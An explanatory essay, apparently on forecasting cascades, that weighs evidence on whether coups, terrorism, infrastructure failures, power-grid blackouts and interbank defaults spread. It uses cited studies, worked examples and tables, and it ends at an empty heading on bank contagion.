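Coups can cluster in a region without one causing another. If coups were ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup would be ten times as likely as a European one to come soon after another in its region, even if the two were unrelated. Yet clusters such as the five coups in sub-Saharan Africa in the first two months of 1966 have persuaded many scholars and politicians that coups are contagious. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, several Latin American presidents warned of a domino effect.

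A team of political scientists used extreme bounds analysis to separate contagion from clustering in data on 448 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. In this method, researchers run a statistical model with every combination of a set of reasonable choices and see how often the result holds. The team varied the time allowed for a coup to spread, from one year to ten, and the other factors they controlled for, such as income and military size. They also defined a connection between countries in seven ways, including region, shared borders, trade, alliances and language. In every model, they accounted for the general frequency of coups in each region and for change over time.

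Of nearly 1.2 million models, 2.1% produced statistically significant evidence that coups spread, which is about what chance would produce. The only partial exception was trade, where such evidence appeared in about one model in six. The same approach gave quite different results for seven other kinds of event, though with fewer models.

| Event | Evidence that it spreads | Where it spreads |
|---|---|---|
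| Protests | Strong | Across regions, to neighbours and within trading blocs |
| Democratic transitions | Strong | Mainly within regions |
| Strikes | Strong | To neighbours, nearby countries and trade partners |
| Civil wars | Moderate | To neighbours and nearby countries |
| Revolutions | Limited | To neighbours only |
| Riots | Weak | Possibly to nearby countries |
| Coups | Almost none | |
| General civil violence | None | |

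The team's explanation is that mass movements have more to gain from a foreign example. Protesters need to learn tactics and to know that strangers will turn out with them, while army officers already know how to use force and can plan a coup in a small group. Governments may also respond to coups elsewhere in the region. They tended to divide their armed forces into more separate organisations afterwards, which makes plotting harder. But the team found no sign that this reduced the number of coups, so it probably doesn't explain why coups fail to spread.

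The collapse of a state is closer to what domino theorists feared. In *Bad Neighbors*, Iqbal and Starr (2008) found that when a state collapses, its neighbours suffer more unrest, civil war and war with other states. The wars spread more strongly than the milder unrest. But collapse itself did not spread to bordering countries, through the surrounding region or worldwide. These findings support forecasts that a failing state will harm its neighbours, but not that the neighbours will fail in turn.

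This is consistent with the finding that general civil violence doesn't spread, because a collapsed state is a much larger shock than a rise in violence. It can leave a neighbour with armed groups on its border and no government to deal with on the other side. Iqbal and Starr also suggest that timely outside intervention may be one reason collapse doesn't spread further. If so, using their result to argue against helping the neighbours could end the intervention that had kept collapse from spreading. State failure is also rare, so a small tendency to spread might not show up in the data.

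### Terrorism

Terrorism seldom spread between neighbouring countries in one study, though it might seem likely to spread more easily than a form of government because terrorist groups can cross borders. In *The Contagious Diffusion of Worldwide Terrorism*, LaFree, Xie and Matanock (2018) examined 115,228 attacks in 148 countries from 1970 to 2013. They classed a country as high if it had more attacks than average and low if it had fewer. They counted a case of spread when a country went from low to high in the year after a neighbour was high. This happened 69 times in 6,216 opportunities, or 1.1%. In 62 of the 69 cases the neighbour also stayed high, which they call the domino effect. Three-fifths of all increases occurred in countries where no neighbour could have been the source.

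The 1.1% understates the chance that violence spreads from a violent country to a quiet neighbour, because the 6,216 opportunities include every year-to-year change in the 148 countries, even those with no violent neighbour and those that already had many attacks. The method can also miss cases. Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan had 58% of the world's attacks in 2013, which raised the average so much that another country's attacks could have multiplied without the country being classed as "high".

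Some cases counted as contagion may not have been. The clearest example of real spread is from Somalia to Kenya. The Islamist group al-Shabaab carried out 61 attacks in Somalia in 2010 and 32 in Kenya the next year. Terrorism also rose in Syria in 2011, after rising in Iraq, but the perpetrators of more than 80% of the Syrian attacks were unknown. LaFree and colleagues expect that requiring evidence of the same group on both sides of a border would reduce the number of cases further.

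O'Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller survey of deadly political violence in 1993. Only 30 of 119 incidents involved activity across a border, and those came from ten conflicts. In the second half of the year, five of ten new outbreaks were next to a country that had already seen violence. He treats this as an even chance, but he doesn't report how many of the countries still at peace had violent neighbours. The result counts against contagion only if about half of them did. He suggests that conflicts cluster in places like the Balkans and the Caucasus because mountains have sheltered many distinct groups there. If so, the conflicts in each cluster have a common cause that is centuries old. He also concedes that one year of news reports is too little to dismiss the domino theory.

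### Who counts as a neighbour?

All these results depend on which countries the researchers treated as connected. A country may trade little with its neighbour and heavily with a country on the other side of the world. Zhukov and Stewart, in *Choosing Your Neighbors*, complain that researchers often choose a definition of connection because the data are available. They recommend asking what has to travel for the trouble to spread, and by what route. For example, a weapons smuggler will probably cross a land border illegally, while a diplomat flies between capitals. Shared borders may therefore suit a study of civil war, while distances between capitals may suit a study of policy.

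In simulated data with known connections between countries, a partly wrong definition of those connections makes researchers more likely to miss real spread. A definition that is the exact opposite of the true one can make it look as if trouble in one country protected the others. A finding that something does not spread is therefore only as reliable as the definition of connections it uses. The coup result is more convincing than most because it held up under nearly all of the seven definitions.

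Leeson and Dean count only land borders, so the Philippines, Taiwan, Japan, Australia and New Zealand have no neighbours in their main analysis and cannot catch changes from other countries. Eisenhower's forecast included all five, and Johnson's list included the Philippines. When Leeson and Dean left islands out of their data for 1951 to 2001, the share of their neighbours' changes that countries caught rose from about 11% to 33%, although it fell to between 12% and 18% once they allowed for worldwide events and permanent differences between countries. At 33%, the effect after three borders would be 3.6% of the original change, which is nearly 30 times the figure with islands included but still small.

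Protest and democratic change seem to spread furthest, often across a whole region, but a change in democracy in the surrounding countries shifts a country's own level of democracy by perhaps a tenth as much, and possibly much less. Civil war mostly spreads to nearby countries, where it can do great damage. There is little evidence that coups or state collapse spread at all. Evidence often supports a government that expects trouble in one country to reach the next, but a government that expects it to spread through four or five countries should have to explain how it would get past the second border.

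## How often do infrastructure failures spread to other sectors, and how far?

Power cuts and telephone outages happen far more often than coups or revolutions, so infrastructure should offer a better base rate for how often one failure causes another. Yet *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that evidence on this was extremely scarce. Experts were already asking governments to regulate infrastructure more closely. They believed that failures spreading between sectors could be catastrophic, were very hard to predict and were becoming more likely, and that the private companies that own most infrastructure spent too little on preventing them.

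### What the news reports show

The 2011 study used a database of infrastructure incidents reported in the news. The same five researchers had earlier written that it held more than 2,375 serious incidents worldwide (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009, *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*). By June 2009 it held more than 4,500 (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*).

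Van Eeten and colleagues found that cascades between sectors are not rare. The reports also gave no evidence of a wide range of unknown dependencies, since most cascades followed a few paths out of energy and telecommunications. Both findings contradicted the prevailing view among experts. These paths ran one way. A power cut might stop the trains, for example, but railway problems seldom disrupted the power company. Most cascades also stopped quickly.

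The first and last of these findings are compatible because a failure can count as a cascade without spreading far. Marieke Klaver, one of the five researchers, later defined a cascading effect as broadly as the German government does, with no minimum length or damage, according to *A domain ontology on cascading effects in critical infrastructures*. If the 2011 study used a similar rule, a telephone exchange that goes down in a power cut counts as a cascade, even if nothing else follows.

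The British report *Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009) uses about six years of British incidents supplied by TNO, a Dutch research organisation that took part in the 2011 study. The incidents apparently come from the same database as that study. Nineteen of them spread to another infrastructure. The report gives the total first as 203 and then as 125, so the share that spread was either 9% or 15%.

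### Wide but shallow

Failures rarely reach infrastructures four or five steps from the first one, according to news-based research summarized in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016). Energy and telecommunications companies supply many sectors directly, so a failure there can affect several sectors in a single step rather than one after another.

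In 2004, a broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site in Rome. The water knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Engineers then had to shut down the cooling plant for repairs, and equipment overheated. Outside the building, Fiumicino airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and many people lost their landline or mobile service. The local power distributor could no longer monitor or control its network remotely. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list all of these as direct effects of the site's failure, which means that at least four sectors were affected, each only one step from the site.

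Planning methods can overstate how far such failures spread. When nobody can estimate the chance that a failure will pass from one infrastructure to the next, Stergiopoulos and colleagues set it to 100%. This is a sensible way to list who might be affected, but if the true chance were 15% at every step, the chance of a four-step chain would be about 0.05%.

Real failures probably don't all have the same chance of spreading, which makes long cascades hard to predict from short ones. Bloomfield and colleagues fitted two models to the British incidents, one that treated every incident alike and one that gave each a hidden "size" that made it more or less likely to grow. They found that cascades become less frequent by about the same proportion with each additional infrastructure they reach, a nearly exponential relationship, but they had only 19 incidents that spread at all.

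A hypothetical example shows why that is too few. In one case, 1,000 failures each have a 15% chance of spreading at every step. In the other, 900 of them have a 10% chance and the remaining 100, which happen when the whole system is under strain, have a 60% chance. The average chance at the first step is 15% in both cases.

| Sectors affected | Failures if all are alike | Failures if 100 are severe |
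|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 150 | 150 |
| At least 3 | 22.5 | 45 |
| At least 4 | 3.4 | 22.5 |
| At least 5 | 0.5 | 13 |

In a record of 125 failures, the first version predicts that about three will reach a third sector, and the second predicts about six. Chance could easily produce that difference, yet a cascade through five sectors is 26 times as likely in the second version. A finding that most cascades stop quickly is therefore good evidence about the next ordinary failure, but much weaker evidence about the rare one that a government fears most.

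### Is there less need for regulation?

Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings undermine the case for more intrusive public oversight. Their conclusion is reasonable for oversight meant to uncover hidden dependencies. If most cascades start in two sectors and follow familiar paths, a regulator that forces every company to map its connections may learn little.

A power company pays to repair its own lines, but its customers bear much of the cost when their factories stop. If failures spread from the power company to other sectors but not back, the company also avoids the disruption it causes there, so it has less reason to prevent it. That seems to favour stricter rules for energy and telecommunications companies in particular. Existing rules may also be one reason that cascades stop early. British hospitals have to keep generators, for instance, and we can't learn what would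 have happened without the generators by counting the power cuts that did no harm in hospitals.

News reports also distort the counts. Journalists ignore many small failures, especially those that affect nobody else, which makes the share that spread look too high. But a reporter who covers a power cut may never hear about the water pump that stopped two days later, which makes cascades look too short. This makes it especially doubtful that failures seldom come back to the sector where they started. Luiijf and colleagues wrote that such two-way effects are "hardly reported", and these effects may be hard to notice from outside. For example, during the British floods of 2007, water in parts of Hull cut the electricity to the pumps that protected the city, which led to more flooding.

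People who run infrastructure also encounter more unexpected dependencies than news reports suggest. Many of the experts Bloomfield and colleagues consulted, including staff at utility companies, had come across some despite knowing the subject well. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in December 2005 exposed one such dependency when it badly damaged a nearby data centre that held patient records and admissions systems for several hospitals, along with a payroll scheme worth about £1.4 billion.

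Official records, like newspapers, are patchy. In *Cross-border impacts on Networks due to natural hazards*, a study for the European Commission, Menoni, Faiella and colleagues (2023) tried to list major incidents that crossed European borders, but found this harder than expected using official and reliable sources. The British report found it unclear who was responsible for collecting such data.

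Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure how much damage each one did. EEPower's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid* describes research on 14,557 disruptions in Italy over ten years and 478 blackouts elsewhere in Europe over three decades. Cascading events accounted for 91% of the power lost and 89% of the recovery time. Those failures spread only within power grids, but damage could be similarly concentrated when failures spread between sectors, with most cascades stopping quickly and the few that don't causing most of the damage.

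### Studying only the disasters

To understand the damaging cases, researchers often start with disasters and work backwards. Homa Bahmani's July 2026 preprint, *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, compares 43 disasters, including Hurricane Katrina and the 2003 North American blackout. The chains of failures averaged about seven steps, which seems to contradict the news data, in which failures rarely got past the third or fourth step.

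The results differ partly because the studies count steps differently. Bahmani includes secondary hazards such as landslides and social effects such as displacement, while the news studies looked at one infrastructure failing after another. Bahmani's selection of cases probably explains more of the difference. A single reviewer screened the 3,673 records that database searches returned. To pass the first screen, a title had to contain a word such as "cascade", "domino" or "compound". Of the 450 papers read in full, 34 qualified, and some of the others were rejected because a hazard had done damage without setting off a cascade. Bahmani then graded the disasters on a five-level scale and dropped those on the two lowest levels. The preprint gives the period as 1980 to 2025, although its list of cases goes back to 1717.

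These choices make sense in a study of how large cascades unfold, but they exclude almost every failure that stopped early, so the sample is selected on the outcome. The average of seven steps therefore describes cascades already known to be large, and a forecaster can't use it to predict how far the next failure will spread. Bahmani warns against treating the figures as estimates of how common cascading disasters are.

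The main conclusion is that severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which functions failed and how the disruption spread. Severity here means how widely a disaster spread and how complex that spread was, not deaths or cost. The 23 most complex disasters with a recorded length averaged 7.57 steps, and the 19 moderate ones averaged 6.47. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 11% of the time (p = 0.112). This is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because 42 disasters are too few to rule out a real difference of one step. The comparison also leaves out the mildest cascades, which were probably the shortest, and this makes any relationship harder to see.

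The claim about functions is plausible, though it has the same weakness. Both moderate and complex disasters most often grew worse when lifelines such as power, water and transport failed. Bahmani also linked each failure to the weaknesses that let it spread, and 403 of the 1,052 links were to a lack of backup or spare capacity. But the systems in which failures stopped early might have had equally poor backups and better luck. It would be more informative to compare Winter Storm Uri, which in 2021 cut the power that heating, water and health care in Texas relied on, with similar cold spells in which the state's grid kept working.

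Even a short chain of failures can do a lot of harm. Bahmani cites a 2024 study by Mühlhofer and colleagues in which cascades accounted for 64% to 89% of service disruptions, often outside the area the original hazard struck.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage. Protection systems disconnected generators in southern Spain, which raised the voltage further and triggered more disconnections.

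Most of the effects on other sectors came directly from the loss of power. Trains stopped between stations, traffic lights went out and many shops could not take card payments. Mobile networks worked at first, then gradually lost service as the batteries at their masts ran down. Hospitals switched to generators. Some effects were less direct, such as people having trouble calling for help without a phone signal, but the blackout did not set off a long series of new failures.

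Earlier blackouts affected similar services. In five major outages in North America, the most significant effects were on heating and cooling in buildings, water, health and road transport, according to *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* (2007). But three of those outages came from hurricanes and one from an ice storm. Storms can block roads and damage waterworks directly, so they may have caused some of those failures themselves. The Iberian blackout came on a mild spring day, so it better shows the effects of losing electricity alone.

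The collapse of the Iberian grid stopped at the Pyrenees because protective devices automatically cut the power lines to France within seconds. A small area on the French side had brief interruptions, but the rest of France kept its power. Anyone forecasting that the blackout would spread from Spain to France and then Germany would have needed to estimate the chance that those devices would fail. France and Morocco then sent power across their borders to help restart the Iberian grid, and operators had restored nearly all supply by the next morning.

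By the standards of the news database, this cascade started in energy, spread mostly in one direction and stopped quickly. But it left tens of millions of people without electricity for hours, so governments can't judge the harm a cascade does by the number of failures in the chain.

### One update, many sectors

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software on Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. That same morning, airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and banks and broadcasters had trouble operating.

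Most of the CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, though people often describe it as a cascade. Computers at hospitals and airlines crashed because both had installed the same update, and the hospitals would have been no better off if every airline had escaped. Peter Roelofsma, in an inaugural lecture at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, describes cascade cyber risk as a domino effect in which an attack on one system leads to failures in connected ones. The CrowdStrike outage did not begin with an attack, and the crashes did not have to pass from one organisation to another.

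After the CrowdStrike update crashed machines, the disruption cascaded at Delta Air Lines, which struggled to get crews and aircraft back into position. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, long after most other airlines had recovered. Better crew scheduling might have prevented that cascade, but it would not have helped the hospitals. CrowdStrike could have protected all its customers by sending the update to a small group of machines first. It withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, which stopped new crashes, but staff had to repair many of the affected machines by hand.

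An outage like this would be hard to code in a news database. A researcher could record it as an information technology failure that spread to aviation, health care and banking, much like the wide, shallow cascades that van Eeten and colleagues found. The count would be correct, but a reader could conclude that each sector needs protection from failures in the others, when the danger came from a product they all used.

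Shared products probably matter more now than when the researchers collected their data, before cloud services were widely used. DIVD's *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem* lists large outages at Microsoft in January 2023, Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 and Cloudflare in November 2025. When many companies rely on the same provider, one outage can affect much of an industry at once without spreading from company to company.

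DIVD also warns of a new way for failures to spread back to the power grid. If energy-intensive equipment came to depend on the cloud, an outage could shut much of it down at once. The sudden drop in demand could unbalance the grid and, in the worst case, set off a cascading shutdown. This would require enough equipment to rely on the same provider and to stop when disconnected instead of continuing under local control. The drop would also have to exceed what the grid's reserves could absorb. In Rome in 2004, the power distributor lost its remote controls and the power stayed on, but that is one case from before the cloud existed. Grid operators could learn more by asking their largest customers what their equipment does when the connection fails.

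## Can power-grid models predict cascading blackouts?

Electricity obeys known physical laws, and utilities record when each line fails, so engineers who study blackouts have an advantage over people who forecast revolutions or count infrastructure failures in the news. If anyone can forecast a cascade from its first failure, these engineers probably can.

A cascade in a power grid often starts when too few lines have to carry too much power. Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 300 megawatts (MW), 100 MW each, and each can safely carry 140 MW. If one line fails, its share moves to the other two almost at once, and they now carry 150 MW each. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree, the current escapes to the ground. Protective devices called relays then disconnect, or "trip", the line. The last line then has to carry all 300 MW, so it trips too. But if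 the city had been using only 240 MW, each remaining line would have carried only 120 MW after the first failure, and no more lines would have tripped.

### The blackout of August 2003

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. Over the next two hours, three of the company's high-voltage lines failed, partly because it had not kept trees clear of them. The power moved to parallel routes, and at 16:05:57 a fourth line, Sammis–Star, tripped under the extra load. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), no one could have averted the cascade after that.

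The failures then spread through Ohio and Michigan. With the western routes cut, power surged anticlockwise around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, towards customers in Michigan and northern Ohio. Many relays made the cascade worse by disconnecting lines that had no fault, because a severe overload can produce the same high current and low voltage that relays use to detect a short circuit. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some places in the United States had no power for four days.

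The cascade stopped partly because the swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and partly because the denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb them. Once every line between the north-east and those networks had tripped, power could no longer flow between them, which left the north-east short of electricity but protected its neighbours. Within the isolated area, most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces balanced supply and demand and kept their power.

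The four line failures were not independent, because each one put more load on the lines that remained. According to FirstEnergy's records, three of the four lines had gone two and a half years without a sustained outage. Multiplying the lines' individual failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would therefore have given a negligible chance of losing all four within about an hour.

### Models in which failure passes to neighbours

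The simplest models treat a grid as a map of points joined by lines. The modeller makes one point fail and applies a rule, such as giving each of its neighbours a 20% chance of failing, or making a point fail once half of its neighbours have. The modeller then applies the rule to each new failure until no more points fail. These topological models are fast and need only a map, which helps because utilities keep most of their data confidential.

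However, a model based only on the map gives the same answer whether the city in the example uses 300 MW or 240 MW. It can also predict the wrong next failure, because a failed line's load moves to parallel routes, which may be some distance away. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2016), by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, concludes that anyone studying how overloads spread needs to model power flows instead.

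In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev and colleagues used a topological model of two networks in which each point depended on a partner in the other, as a power station might depend on a communications hub and the hub on the station. A point failed if its partner failed or if it lost its connection to the main part of its own network. Failures could then pass back and forth, and both networks could collapse suddenly after damage that either would have survived alone. This suggested that linking infrastructures makes them more fragile.

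*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) compared a simple model of cascading failure with others that represented the physics of a power grid. In the simple model, closer links between power and communications made the system more vulnerable. In most of the realistic models, closer links made the system more robust, because a grid with good communications can respond to an overload before it spreads. Among the realistic models, the links increased vulnerability only in an extreme version where losing communications immediately disabled the grid.

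The mathematics of the 2010 result still holds for networks in which a node always fails when its partner does. It is unclear how many real networks are like that. Rome's grid, at least, was not, because the power stayed on in 2004 when the distributor lost its remote controls. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) still cites research finding that coupled networks can amplify cascades. But it warns that purely topological assumptions can mislead, because failures also spread through operational dependencies, such as a grid's reliance on communications for monitoring and control.

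Buldyrev later co-authored *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (Spiewak, Soltan and colleagues, 2018), which modelled power flows in the grid of the western United States. In the simulations, losing one line led either to an insignificant loss of power or to a major blackout, with more than 20% of demand unmet. The small loss was likely if every line could carry more than twice its initial load. With less spare capacity, a major blackout was likely across a broad range of settings. Major blackouts began with a quiet period in which few lines overloaded, much like the hour before Sammis–Star tripped. The team suggests that intervening during this period could greatly reduce the risk.

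### How the OPA model works

The OPA model, named after the three institutions that developed it, calculates power flows and also simulates how engineers strengthen a grid over the years. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), describe how it simulates each day:

1. The program sets the generators to meet demand.
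2. Every line has a small chance of failing at random. With the settings they used, this happens to about one line in the whole network every nine days.
3. After a failure, the program looks for a new way to supply everyone and cuts customers off only where it has to.
4. Any line that became overloaded in the process has a fixed chance of tripping.
5. The program repeats the third and fourth steps until no more lines trip. The demand it has cut off by then is the size of the blackout.

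The program raises demand slightly after each simulated day, by about 2% a year. After a blackout, it adds 7% to the capacity of the lines involved. It also adds generators when reserves run low. Growing demand therefore uses up spare capacity while repairs and upgrades restore it, and the simulated grid never becomes completely safe.

OPA leaves out much of what happens in a real blackout. For example, its flow calculation treats voltage as constant, so it could not reproduce the rising voltages that brought down the Iberian grid in 2025. It estimates risk over decades for a changing grid, and Carreras and colleagues say it does not give the short-term risk for a grid as it stands.

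### Testing OPA against recorded blackouts

Recorded blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are much more common than conventional risk analysis predicts. Bialek and colleagues report about 13 North American blackouts a year above roughly 300 MW. As a rough illustration, suppose that the number of blackouts above a given size halves each time that size doubles. A blackout at least as large as the one in 2003, which cut off 61,800 MW, would then happen about once in 16 years. If sizes above 300 MW instead followed an exponential curve and exceeded 300 MW by an average of 1,000 MW, a blackout that large would practically never happen.

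Carreras and colleagues tested the OPA model on the western North American grid, using official blackout records and one western utility's records of 8,864 line outages over ten years. They started with a simplified network of 1,553 junctions and looked for settings that made the model match the records, using runs of 200,000 simulated days, or nearly 550 years. They then adjusted the failure probabilities for the number of lines in a network of 2,504 junctions and ran the model again. Blackout sizes, the number of lines lost and the rate of spread all agreed fairly well with the records.

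The same method failed badly on the most detailed network, which had 19,402 junctions. More than half of its lines were on branches that led away from the main mesh, compared with 11% in the smallest network. When the team cut the chance that an overloaded line on these branches would trip to a tenth, the results matched again. They made the change because losing a line on such a branch always cuts somebody off, which always leads to an upgrade in the model, so these lines would otherwise be upgraded too often.

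This is a weaker test than the word "validating" suggests, because they chose the correction to make the model fit the records. The 2,504-junction result is better evidence, since they did not search for new settings, but it involves the same grid and data. Bialek and colleagues describe a test of OPA-type models in north-eastern China that avoids part of the problem. The modellers set the frequency of blackouts to match reality, and the distribution of sizes then also agreed with Chinese records. A stricter test would keep the same settings and check whether the model also fits the next ten years of blackouts.

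### Counting failures without a map

A branching process ignores both the map and the electricity, and simply counts failures in generations. If r is the propagation rate, one initial failure causes r further failures on average, those cause r², and so on. When r is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The table also gives the result for a typical case, assuming that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events.

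| Propagation rate | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 2 |

A small error in a rate near 1 can therefore double the forecast. Two grids with rates of 0.9 and 0.95 would look almost identical on most days, because half of the cascades in each would end after one or two failures. They would differ in their rare long cascades, which raise the average. Measuring the rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take records of roughly 1,400 failures.

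Large utilities have that many, so the rate is measurable for power lines, but it isn't constant. In data from the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the north-western United States, Bialek and colleagues report that the rate rises as a cascade continues and then appears to level off. If the first failure causes 0.5 others on average and every later one causes 0.9, the expected total is 6 failures, compared with 2 if every failure caused 0.5. The rate should also be higher on a hot afternoon, when lines are close to their limits, than on a mild night, so a ten-year average doesn't describe either.

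At a rate of 1 or above, the formula has no finite answer. A real cascade still ends, because the grid runs out of lines or breaks into separate areas, as it did in 2003. A branching process doesn't show where that will happen.

### A 4% chance of what?

In *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures*, Hoff, Sparks and colleagues (2025) estimated how often power failures in Phoenix, Arizona, would spread to the water supply. They built artificial power and water networks for the city and made transmission lines fail in 120,000 simulations. In 89% of them, the failures caused no outages at substations or in the water system. About 3.69% led to what the team calls large cascading failures across both systems.

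The simulations behind that figure began with failed lines, so it is not the chance of widespread outages if one critical substation fails. Each run started with one to four lines failing at once, and the runs were divided equally among the four possibilities. Real grids lose one line far more often than four at once, so a more realistic mix would probably have produced a lower percentage. One substation failed in every run in which the failures spread to more lines, but the researchers could not explain why.

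The word "large" also overstates most of these failures. The 3.69% is the share of runs in which at least one water pump lost power (4,427 runs). In more than half of those, water pressure fell below an acceptable level at no more than 24 of the network's 47,115 points. Pressure fell that low at more than 4,000 points, or about 9% of the network, in 1,026 runs, which is 0.9% of the total. Even 0.9% may be too high for a short power cut, because Phoenix has water tanks and backup generators, which the model leaves out.

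Only the utilities have the data needed to validate the figure. They could run the same failures on their confidential models of the real networks, with tanks and generators included, and weight the results by how often one, two, three or four lines have actually failed together. They could then compare the forecast with what happens after real line failures. If 3.69% were right, the chance of 80 comparable failures in a row without a pump losing power would be only about 5%, so a run like that would be good evidence that the figure is too high.

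### Sizes and paths

Models like OPA can reproduce how often blackouts of different sizes occur, but they are much worse at predicting which lines will fail and in what order. Bialek and colleagues think requiring a model to match a real sequence exactly is too strict a test, because even the real grid can respond differently to similar failures on different days. A line close to its limit may trip one day and hold the next, and later failures depend on whether it trips.

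Engineers can sometimes reproduce a blackout after the event. One team reproduced the cascade of 10 August 1996, which affected 7.5 million customers in western North America, but only after making substantial adjustments to its model. Adjustments that help explain the 1996 blackout may not help with the next one. Even with measurements from across the grid and months to study them, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warned that it might never be possible to completely prove its account of the fastest events in the 2003 blackout.

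The early steps of a cascade are easier to forecast than the later ones. When researchers compared a simulator of the Italian grid with a more detailed model, the two agreed well while lines were slowly overloading but diverged later, as other mechanisms took over. Another program tested about 31,000 combinations of failures on a model of the eastern US grid and found some possible cascade triggers that the utilities had not known about. A utility can address such triggers without knowing how each cascade would end. In a related project, the program found that the grid's existing controls could prevent every cascade it had identified.

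In 2016, Bialek and colleagues reviewed programs that simulate cascading failures and found "no consistency in results" among the programs and no agreement on how much detail a model needs. *A review on simulation models of cascading failures in power systems* (2023) still describes simulating cascades as exceptionally challenging, because a cascade involves processes that run at very different speeds.

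A government can therefore use these models to decide roughly how much to spend on preparing for large blackouts, and a utility can use them to find dangerous combinations of first failures. Neither should rely on them to predict which city will lose power at the tenth step. Forecasters who claim to know the tenth step of a cascade through banks or governments should explain how they can do better than power engineers, since they have no equivalent of the power-flow equations and far fewer recorded failures to study.

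## Can models of bank contagion predict a financial crisis?

Bank regulators have balance sheets that show how much each bank has lent and how large a loss it can bear. Researchers use these to simulate how one bank's failure might bring down others, because they have few real cases to study. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on its loans to other banks, although he thought the 1974 collapse of Germany's Herstatt bank came close.

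Such losses may be too small to matter, or governments may have stepped in before the losses could cause other banks to fail. Upper cites a study of 104 bank failures, almost three-quarters of which involved a bailout of some kind, so we can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

### A three-bank example

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, and it is the most the bank can lose before it becomes insolvent. Suppose Bank A has borrowed £10 million from Bank B and £6 million from Bank C, and B has borrowed £8 million from C. B has £5 million of capital and C has £8 million. A then fails because of a fraud. The usual simulation works like this:

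1. Each bank that lent to A loses a fixed share of its loan.
2. Any bank whose total loss exceeds its capital defaults.
3. Banks that lent to the newly failed bank add this loss to their earlier ones, and the program repeats the second step until no more banks default.

| Share of each loan lost | B's loss (capital £5m) | C's loss (capital £8m) | Banks that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £4m | £2.4m | A |
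| 55% | £5.5m | £3.3m + £4.4m = £7.7m | A and B |
| 60% | £6m | £3.6m + £4.8m = £8.4m | A, B and C |

If creditors lose 60% of what a failed bank owes them, C could have absorbed A's default alone, but not A's and B's together. If they lose 40%, no other bank fails after A. The forecast therefore depends on the share lost, which nobody knows when a bank fails. Herstatt's creditors had recovered 72% of their money by 1999, 25 years after the collapse. Creditors of the international bank BCCI reportedly expected to lose almost everything, but got back about half.

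Most researchers try a range of values. Eisenberg and Noe's more exact method calculates what each failed bank can still pay, and allows for later defaults that reduce what the first bank can repay.

### What the simulations found before 2008

Upper reviewed more than 15 such studies and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could destroy a substantial part of a banking system. He had said much the same in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, published in August 2007, about a year before the worst of the financial crisis.

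In the models' worst cases, contagion brought down banks with 20% of the banking system's assets in Belgium and 16% in Italy and the United Kingdom. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. The highest figures were for Germany and the Netherlands, where about three-quarters of the system could fail, but neither scenario could have happened. The German scenario ignored guarantees from the state and other banks, and including them cut the figure to 15%. The Dutch scenario treated all the other banks in Europe as a single bank and assumed that it failed. The failure of one Dutch bank brought down at most 7% of the system.

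These results depend on data about who lent to whom, which are often missing. Researchers who know only each bank's total lending usually assume that it spread its loans as evenly as possible. This assumption tends to make contagion look less likely, because every bank takes a small share of each loss, but more severe when it happens, because every bank is connected to every other. Two studies, of the United States and Denmark, instead inferred the loans from payment records. They found little contagion, but they covered only overnight loans.

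A bigger weakness is that most of the studies assumed that one bank fails unexpectedly while the others are healthy, whereas most real banking crises start with a shock that hits several banks at once. Studies of Austrian and British banks did include shared shocks. In those studies, banks failed far more often because of losses from outside the banking system than because another bank had defaulted, but contagion became much more likely once a shared shock had weakened the banks.

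### Rare failures that reach every bank

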